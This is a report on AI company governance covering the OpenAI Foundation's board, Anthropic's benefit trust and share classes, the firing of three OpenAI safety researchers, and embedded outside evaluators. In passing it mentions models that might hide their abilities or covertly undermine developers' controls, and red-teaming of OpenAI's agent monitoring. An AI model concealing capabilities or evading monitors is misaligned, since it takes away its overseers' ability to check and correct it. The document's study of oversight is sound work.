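Vélez and Vince, the bank executives appointed in July 2026, joined both boards, so their appointments did not help meet the deadline and increased the overlap from seven people to nine. The Foundation now has eleven directors, and all but Kolter and Christiano are also directors of the company.

Vélez founded Nubank, a digital bank in Latin America, and Vince runs BNY, a much older bank that looks after other institutions' assets. In Dina's report, Taylor says their experience will matter "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world". They may be useful on the audit committee of a company that is preparing to sell shares to the public. But both banks are OpenAI customers, important enough for OpenAI to feature them on its website, according to Not For Private Gain. A customer might want better safeguards, faster access to a new model, or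 both. Neither man is an OpenAI employee, so the board can find them independent if it concludes that these ties would not affect their judgment.

Critics doubt that directors can control a company whose board they also sit on. When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Experts and advocates similarly said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the company could end up making the decisions in numerous ways. Kolter's testimony about two delayed releases has since weakened Weissman's argument, but only on safety.

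If all eleven Foundation directors voted, the Foundation would need six votes to remove a director of the company against the wishes of the company's board. Kolter and Christiano would need support from four of the nine directors who sit on both boards, and those nine would be judging a colleague. The same nine would also be on both sides of any disagreement between the Foundation and the company about money or staff.

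The two may be outnumbered even on the safety committee. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman still serve, three of its five members are also directors of the company. Altman is not a member, but he is one of the eleven people who choose the committee's future members, unless he recuses himself.

In its defense, OpenAI says the Foundation has the legal power that matters. When OpenAI appointed Christiano, it wrote that its governance is "stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". There is also a practical case for sharing directors, because those who sit on both boards routinely hear about the business. McCauley complained that the old board depended on Altman to learn what was happening inside the company, and a Foundation full of outsiders might have power over a company it barely understood. The directors must also take annual training on their separate duties, although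 the company's own chief compliance officer gives it with outside lawyers.

These arguments justify sharing some directors better than they justify sharing nine out of eleven. Kolter and Christiano already attend the company's meetings as observers, so the Foundation could give more of its directors the same access without making them directors of the company. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and one of the people behind Not For Private Gain, told O'Brien in 2025 that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if the directors took them seriously, but could otherwise be just words on paper. He thought Kolter was a good choice and was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

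OpenAI is considering a stock market listing as soon as 2027, which would bring in many new shareholders with no commitment to the mission. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contract would survive a listing. If the listing required the Foundation to give up some of its rights to appoint directors, the Foundation's board would have to consent and Bonta would get 21 days' notice.

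## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic tried to settle who would choose its directors before a dispute arose. Its founders, who had left OpenAI, set it up in 2021 as a public benefit corporation that aims to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which now has the right to elect four of the seven directors. The trust has no claim on Anthropic's profits, whereas the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in the business it controls.

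### How the trust works

When Anthropic closed a funding round in May 2023, it changed its charter to create Class T shares, which only the trust may hold. The shares carry no dividends and no vote on general shareholder matters, but they let the trustees elect and remove a set number of directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by the trust's designers, explains that the trustees could at first elect one of five directors, then two and then three as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising targets. Anthropic promised in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any event.

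The trustees also advise the board and executives, and Anthropic must warn them before it takes certain major steps. Under the charter in force before the company's stock-market listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). But the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If they think a model is too dangerous to release, they have to persuade the directors or replace them.

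The trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and can be reappointed any number of times. The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). They therefore choose their own successors, as OpenAI's nonprofit directors do, though the short terms give them a regular chance to decline to reappoint a colleague.

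Trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly, but they could own some indirectly, for example through an index fund, now that the company is listed. Even a trustee with no stock might have a reason to stay on good terms with the founders. One who runs a charity might hope for donations from them, since each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. These interests are much weaker than those of an executive whose fortune depends on the share price.

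Four people were serving as trustees in October 2026, and one place was empty:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and previously helped to run GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine, a former foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain, heads a think tank, the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke, a Nobel laureate in economics and former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
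- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined that October.

None of the four made a career in AI safety research, though Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees, did. He is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The trust had also appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, but he was no longer a trustee by October.

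### The directors the trust has elected

| Director | Background | Joined | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder and chief executive of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | Resigned in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Lead independent director |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and former Trump White House official | February 2026 | On the safety and risk committee |
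| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis | April 2026 | On the safety and risk committee |

When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it did not say who had elected him, but loops worked out that it must have been the trust, since other shareholders had filled the remaining seats.

The trust was slow to use its rights. Starting in May 2023, it could elect a director, but it took about a year to choose Kreps. By February 2026 the board had grown to seven seats, and the trust could fill four of them. Anthropic announced in April that Narasimhan's appointment had given trust-elected directors a majority, about a year before the four-year deadline.

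That majority lasted only until Kreps resigned the following month. His seat was still empty in late October, which left the board evenly split between the trust's three directors and three others: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, who chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. Under the pre-listing charter, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. The trust therefore had the right to a majority of the seats, but its directors could not outvote the others while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

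The trustees' main power is to elect directors, and they give up part of it each month that a seat stays empty. There may be a good reason for the delay, since suitable directors are hard to find. Many people who understand AI work for a competitor, a supplier or a large customer.

### Five kinds of shares

Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of shares. (Its Class N is unrelated to the OpenAI shares of the same name.)

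| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
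| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the other three directors. Because the Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, the founders can fill all three seats when they agree. Issuing more stock does not dilute their control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that the founders could give away 98% of their shares and keep that control.

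Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, almost all of it non-voting. But both also sell Anthropic computing power, and Zinner notes that suppliers have contractual rights over matters such as when Anthropic can draw financing. This isn't evidence that they have pressured the company, but Microsoft had a great deal of influence over OpenAI in 2023 without a vote on its board.

### Removing the chief executive

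If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei but the other founders supported him, the founders' 50.1% would not protect him directly, because only the board can dismiss a chief executive. With all seven seats filled, the trust's four directors could dismiss him by voting together.

With one of the trust's seats empty, a three-three tie would leave him in his job. But if he stayed out of the meeting because of his personal interest, the trust's three directors would be a majority of the five remaining.

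The directors the trust elects might also disagree with the trustees. These directors owe their duties to Anthropic and its shareholders, and the trustees cannot tell them how to vote. The trustees could replace them, but with limits on one of the four seats. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that this seat is "designated". If the trust nominates someone for it, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote.

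The trust therefore freely chooses three directors, and the founders also choose three. The designated director can decide any dispute between the two groups, much like the tie-breaking director at a venture-backed start-up, but if the trust and the committee cannot agree on who that director should be, the staff decide. The month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would get tie-breaking votes on some issues.

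Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally requires independent directors to control nominations. It exempts companies where one holder elects most of the board, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. In a dispute about her brother's job, she could help decide whether the trust's choice of director went to the staff. Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules might require her to stand aside.

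The staff would then be voting on a seat that could decide whether their chief executive stayed. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed Altman in 2023 without seeing the evidence against him, and Anthropic's might do the same for Amodei. Many of them also own stock, so they could lose money if his dismissal hurt the company. A formal vote still has some advantages over a threat to resign, because the trustees could make their case and employees could support them without leaving. But employees who lost the vote could still resign, and a competitor or supplier could offer jobs to the whole team.

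Amodei could remain a director even if he lost his job. The seven founders behind the founders' share, including Amodei, would decide whether he kept his board seat. At OpenAI, by contrast, the directors who dismissed Altman could also remove him from the board.

### Selling the company

A sale by merger normally needs approval from the board and then from holders of a majority of the votes, so the trust and the founders can each block one. If the trust's four directors opposed an offer, it would not go to a shareholder vote. If the board approved an offer and every public shareholder voted for it, the founders could still defeat it by 50.1% to 49.9%.

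A hostile buyer could not get around them by buying shares on the stock market, because the Class A shares together carry at most 49.9% of the general vote. The directors could also reject a high price if they thought the buyer would neglect the company's purpose.

The result depends on the founders staying united. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote, their share of the vote is split in the same proportion as the Class A vote. For example, if three founders favored a sale, three opposed it and one abstained, while 60% of Class A votes were in favor, the founders' share would also be counted as 60% in favor. Public shareholders would then decide the outcome.

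The trust's veto could also fail. With one of its seats empty, a vote on a sale could tie, and Amodei could break the tie in favor of selling if the pre-listing rule still applied and he had no conflict of interest.

### Changing or ending the trust

Anthropic calls the trust an experiment and says that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier critique from the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that this provision might make the trust worthless. Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. If a few large investors could have met the threshold, they could have taken away the trustees' powers as soon as the trustees used them.

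The Wall Street Journal reported that even in October 2026, Anthropic had kept the terms private until just before its filing. Bilanz published the article in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

TechCrunch's account of the filing answers much of the critique. The trust will outlast the founders' control and continue until an 85% shareholder vote ends it or the trust gives up its role with the board's approval. Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. If they opposed ending the trust, holders of about 94% of the remaining shares would have to vote to end it. Amazon's and Google's shares have no vote on general matters, and if they did not count here either, the founders could come close to blocking the change on their own.

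If investors wanted to abolish the trust and the founders sided with the trustees, the trust would almost certainly survive. If the founders joined the investors, abolishing the trust would still require votes from nearly every large shareholder and enough small ones.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The designated seat gives the founders an easier way to limit the trust, without amending anything. They could block a nominee, or keep a director whom the trustees wanted to remove, but apparently could not install someone of their own. That would often be enough, because the trust needs the fourth seat for its majority.

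The trustees and the board could also agree to weaken the trust. The 85% threshold would not prevent that, and the trustees elect most of the directors whose approval they would need. As at the OpenAI Foundation, the structure protects the mission better from investors than from the people responsible for upholding it.

### When the founders' control ends

The founders' share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. The founders may also choose to end their control any time from ten years after the listing. Class A shareholders would then elect the three directors the founders now choose, and the trust would still elect four.

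At that point the board will also split into three groups serving three-year terms, so that only one group faces election each year. Large American companies have mostly abandoned this arrangement because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders. It would slow down both hostile buyers and investors with reasonable complaints about how the company was run.

Until then, public shareholders have few ways to influence Anthropic. According to the filing, they generally cannot affect director elections or other votes, "regardless of how they vote". They can sell their shares, sue if the company misleads them, or hope the founders disagree.

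The listing makes it easier to sue directors for neglecting the company's purpose. Before it, the shareholders suing had to own 2% of the stock between them, which would be worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected for Anthropic. Now they need only $2 million worth, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. A pension fund or a group of committed small investors could now bring a case, though they would probably lose because courts defer so much to directors.

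### Can trustees without stock protect the mission?

The case for the trust is that Anthropic needs people who can accept a lower profit. Its founders and employees own stock, and its investors bought theirs to make money. If a dangerous model could bring in $50 billion in sales, a trustee would lose nothing by electing directors who would hold it back. The founders built the company around AI safety and may be just as cautious, but the trust does not depend on their staying that way. Bernanke said when he joined the trust that the results of AI would depend partly on "the institutions we build around it".

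Owning no stock removes a reason for trustees to decide badly, but it does not give them knowledge or courage. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called the selection of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He found the structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen. He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

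Shah is the only one of those first trustees still serving, so the founders' direct influence has faded. But the first trustees chose their successors, and trustees tend to pick people they can work with. The nominating committee's right to hear about appointments in advance also gives Daniela Amodei a chance to object privately. A founder who knows the mission well may give good advice, but outsiders would find it hard to tell advice from pressure.

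The trustees' expertise is another concern. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Its members know about public health, national security, finance and physics, and Narasimhan has spent years getting medicines through strict safety regulation. These backgrounds are relevant because Anthropic's products could affect all those fields. They would help less if the trustees had to decide which of Anthropic's researchers to believe in a dispute about whether a model was hiding its abilities.

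Getting information is probably the larger problem for the trustees, who work part time and learn about the company mainly from its executives and directors. McCauley had the same difficulty as a director of OpenAI. The right to advance notice helps with a few major events, such as a large transfer of shares, but is less useful for a warning sign in a safety test, which the trustees might not know to ask about. Anthropic has agreed to give evaluators from the nonprofit METR continuing access, and their findings could be a second source of information if they reach the trustees in time.

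It is also unclear who would make the final decision to hold back a model. Frazier did not recall any explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that management defer to the board on such decisions. OpenAI's safety committee, by comparison, has written authority to halt a release. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee of two trust-elected directors, Liddell and Narasimhan, but it is unclear whether they can stop a release on their own. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues more broadly in Fortune that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery".

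Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, views the filing more favorably, writing that it does show who can pause a release. He wants investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Until the listing, Anthropic's executives could explain a delay privately to a few large investors. Now a delay could make the share price fall within minutes, and many of the people who would have to recommend a delay own the shares.

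### Has anything tested the trust?

The trustees and Anthropic's management have not openly clashed. The company's best-known dispute of 2026 was with the Pentagon, which labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Management took that position, and there is no public sign that the trustees disagreed, so the dispute did not test the trust's power over the company.

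The changes before the listing came closer to a test, because they affected the trust's own position. Anthropic had never given its leaders extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and a separate class of investors had elected Razavi. The new structure let the founders decide all three seats. It also created the employees' shares, which gave staff their vote on the trust's designated director.

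The trust kept its four seats, and investors gave up more than it did. But if the staff vote was a new restriction, the trustees could no longer freely choose a majority of the board. Delaware law generally lets a class of shares vote on charter changes that harm its special rights, so the trustees probably had to consent. They may have thought the staff vote was a sensible check on five people whom nobody outside the trust elects, or they may not have wanted to delay the largest stock-market listing in history. Neither Anthropic nor the trustees have said publicly whether anyone objected.

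## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers and the use of outside assessors

Trustees and part-time directors depend on employees and outside experts to tell them about an AI company's safety problems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation.

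### The allegations and the answers

The other two were Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization.

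A week later, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied wrongdoing and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

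Each of the three described a different dispute. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. The head of safety said the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. In their letter, the three argued that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the unprecedented investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies in place at the time.

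Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email account. She said she had permission to use the account for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove her access when she no longer needed it and asked them to. Messages to both of them arrived in one inbox. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

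Balesni had been working with other AI companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. He said he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

OpenAI told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not describe them or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. Both sides could be partly right. Korbak's job may have required him to talk to METR, but he could still have shared something he was not allowed to. OpenAI also had real secrets to protect, since an investigation of a hacking incident can expose weaknesses that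 others could exploit. But outsiders have not seen the rules that OpenAI calls clear, so they cannot tell whether the three researchers broke them or OpenAI changed its mind about conduct it used to accept.

### An investigation without public findings

CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) calls the investigation an internal probe. OpenAI has not named the investigators or said who they reported to. If they reported to management, the people whose safety work METR had examined would also have judged the employee who dealt with METR. Their findings could still be correct, but boards use special committees to avoid this kind of conflict of interest.

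The researchers say they had no chance to answer rumors that they had shared a board-level memo, because OpenAI never raised the matter with them. They did not say whether anyone interviewed them about the other matters. Korbak's description of his meeting suggests that OpenAI had already decided by then. In 2024, OpenAI published WilmerHale's finding that the previous directors had dismissed Altman without letting him address their concerns, so the company had reason to know that such a dismissal could look bad.

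OpenAI issued two short statements, and the public learned even less from them than from the WilmerHale review. A company normally has good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but those reasons are weaker once it has accused people of a breach of trust and they have discussed their own cases, all in public.

An independent investigator could check much of this fairly quickly. The IT department should have a record of Wang's requests, METR knows what Korbak sent it, and Balesni's managers can say what he told them. The investigator could publish a conclusion on each allegation without revealing the confidential information.

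The three researchers sent their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. By early December, none of them had publicly replied or announced an independent inquiry, though they may have replied privately. The only public answer came from OpenAI, whose decision the researchers were disputing.

The committee has authority over safety and security practices but probably cannot reverse a dismissal. It could ask whether the dismissals had made staff less willing to report problems or to help METR. A fuller inquiry would need careful staffing, because any director who had discussed Balesni's work with him would be a witness, and Christiano might have to stand aside from questions about METR, which began as a project of the nonprofit he founded.

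OpenAI says in its *Raising Concerns Policy* that it does not tolerate retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith. The policy is of limited help here because OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing the three researchers is that they mishandled information. An employee who gives an outside evaluator evidence of a safety problem may be both raising a concern and mishandling information, and when the company investigates itself, it also decides which description applies.

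The researchers asked OpenAI to publish clear rules on working with outside safety organizations and to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company. They worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR, but it did not, and in November it signed agreements with METR and three other organizations.

### Continuing access instead of a review after a crisis

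An outside review usually begins after something has gone wrong and ends when the reviewers report their findings. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who, by agreement with an AI company, has continuing access inside it and can look for problems before anyone complains.

The case for this access is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an outsider cannot judge from the model alone.

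In September 2026, leaders of AI companies called for more control over the pace of AI development, starting with embedded evaluators, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators the access its employees have, and on 12 September Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

Anthropic described its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Six METR staff members have employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

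Anthropic likens the six to resident bank examiners, government inspectors who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their authority, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank cannot send its examiners away. Even so, METR's staff can look for information themselves, which OpenAI's old board could not easily do.

### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. The pilots' terms differ considerably from one another and from METR's terms at Anthropic.

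| Assessor | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Its own reports, with narrow redactions by Anthropic |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run, within which METR sets its own priorities; an assessment of monitoring systems may follow | Its findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, records and staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
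| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | A report, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to help find and fix problems in training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

None of the four has said publicly that they have the power to stop OpenAI from training or releasing a model. They can influence the company by persuading its staff, or by informing its Safety and Security Committee or the public.

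Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. They can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

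Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is also barred from publishing results about internal-only models. This is a larger restriction, since unreleased models can do serious damage, as the Hugging Face attack showed, but the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings. WilmerHale, by contrast, left no written report that a later director could read.

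Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI request redactions to protect confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. If evidence is removed, Apollo can explain how that affects readers' ability to judge its work. Readers may therefore be unable to check a conclusion, but they will know that evidence is missing.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the principles OpenAI announced in September also include time to fix what the assessors find before publication. A delay is easy to justify when a report would reveal a security weakness, but less so when it would show that executives ignored a warning, especially if the company is about to release a model or sell shares. A long enough delay could have much the same effect as blocking publication.

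### Money and the next contract

Transluce and its staff are not accepting payment for the pilot. OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and workspace, which is reasonable because a nonprofit could not easily afford to test such large models. The DeepMind Health reviewers also began unpaid but later chose to take a fee. Paying assessors isn't necessarily worse, as long as someone other than the company's management decides whether they get paid again.

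Goodfire's position is more awkward. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but Goodfire has more reason than most firms to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which might still want to buy it. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work. That work may make models safer, but it gives outsiders weaker evidence than an assessment whose main purpose is to inform them.

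A company may also never need to dismiss an assessor, because it can let a pilot end. Transluce's ends after six weeks and Apollo's after four months, and OpenAI can decline to renew either. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while negotiating for better access. The report may still be frank, and Transluce's promise to publish refusals gives OpenAI a reason to be generous with access. Anthropic could presumably also end or narrow METR's access, though it would have to explain a very public reversal.

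### The dispute over Apollo's access

OpenAI's program drew criticism almost at once. Many safety researchers thought it fell far short of what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but agreed that the terms did not meet the September pledge.

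By 4 December, Apollo was complaining too. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it had expected to study models throughout their training, testing and use inside OpenAI. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full assignment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterized the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" while talks continued, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

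OpenAI had promised "selected" models and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training) for the first stage of Apollo's work, wording that allowed it to start small. But Apollo was supposed to assess four broad claims, including that models had not tried to undermine their developers' controls during internal use. Records from one part of one model's training could hardly support such a claim. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient for the assessment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the original terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

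A law firm's mandate can be narrowed in the same way, but the public rarely hears about it. Apollo had negotiated the right to explain its working conditions publicly, and the dispute became public less than a month after the announcement, while OpenAI still had time to widen Apollo's access. That is an advantage over a private review. But an assessor's position is still weak, since Apollo could complain about the missing records but could not demand them.

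### Can assessors examine executives?

The announced assignments cover models, training, tests and monitoring. None gives an assessor a clear mandate to examine decisions by executives or directors, even though Anthropic's terms may let METR see more of management's conduct, because employee-like access could include internal discussions.

Assessors can still find evidence that bears on management. Transluce will see documents in which OpenAI explains why it considers its models safe enough. If the tests don't support those arguments, the committee can ask who approved the arguments. An assessor with access to the right records in 2022 might also have noticed that a committee had approved only one of three enhancements to GPT-4, but would not have been assigned to find out whether Altman had misled the board about the approvals. Nor would any of the November agreements settle whether OpenAI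 treated Korbak, Wang and Balesni fairly.

METR has already shown that continuing scrutiny can change a company's practice without anyone losing their job, which is a better result than most governance reviews have achieved. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a three-week test in which one of its researchers and another from Redwood Research had deep access. They found that OpenAI was not monitoring an important stage of training when the work began. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors this stage for all its most capable models.

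Outside assessment depends on employees speaking candidly. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule keeps rumors out of the reports, and Apollo can disclose a refusal to confirm. But before researchers tell Apollo about a problem, they need to trust that they are allowed to talk to it. Korbak says he lost his job over the way he spoke to METR, and OpenAI has not published enough for his former colleagues to know what he supposedly did wrong.

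### Audits that need less consent

The White House has put some pressure on companies to accept outside review. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI and other companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

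OpenAI says its November agreements fulfill its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If so, a company can comply while choosing its own assessors and deciding what they see. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, sees the dismissals of the three researchers as a warning about this approach. An auditor alone would not have protected them, since OpenAI had already brought in METR when it dismissed METR's main technical contact.

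Illinois goes further with a law signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A company covered by the law will not be able to avoid an audit just by letting a pilot expire. But a compulsory audit can still be weak if management picks the auditor, limits which records the auditor sees and decides what to publish.

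Financial auditing offers some ways to reduce that control. At listed American companies, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor. Since the Enron scandal, auditors have also faced limits on selling other services to the companies they audit. Similar limits in AI would make it hard for one firm to do both Goodfire's kind of work and an official audit. A listed company that replaces its auditor must report the change and any recent disagreements with it. A similar rule for AI would have required OpenAI to disclose a dispute like Apollo's even if the assessor had not negotiated the right to talk about it.

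Legislators could also give auditors a right to the records they need and protect employees from dismissal for answering auditors' questions. Companies would still need protection for trade secrets and security details, so the full report could go to a regulator and a redacted version to the public. Audits that checked whether a company followed its own safety rules would cover some of the executives' decisions that the current pilots leave out.

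According to Faisal, OpenAI has argued that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate advanced models, and that companies can keep themselves safe by hosting outside assessors. The first point may be right, but it does not show that assessors' access should depend on the company's consent. The government already requires listed companies to hire private firms to audit their accounts, and it sets the rules those firms must follow.

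## Uber in 2017 and the evidence from other companies

AI companies have disclosed little about their boardroom disputes, most of which are recent. The ride-hailing company Uber went through a similar dispute in 2017, which left a fuller record, and enough time has passed to see what followed. Its co-founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, faced an outside review, a revolt by investors and a lawsuit over board seats. Courts and researchers have also spent decades examining when directors are independent and whether their independence matters.

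### The Holder review

On 19 February 2017, Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published a blog post alleging harassment, discrimination and retaliation at the company. The next day, Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and Tammy Albarrán, his partner at the law firm Covington & Burling, to conduct a review (Covington & Burling, 2017, introduction). The board created a special committee to oversee the review on 1 March, nine days after Uber hired the lawyers. The committee therefore did not choose its own firm, which guides to such reviews recommend doing.

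Holder had also worked for Uber before. In 2016 he wrote to officials on its behalf to oppose fingerprint checks for drivers. Mitch and Freada Kapor, early investors in the company, publicly criticized his appointment, partly because of this earlier work.

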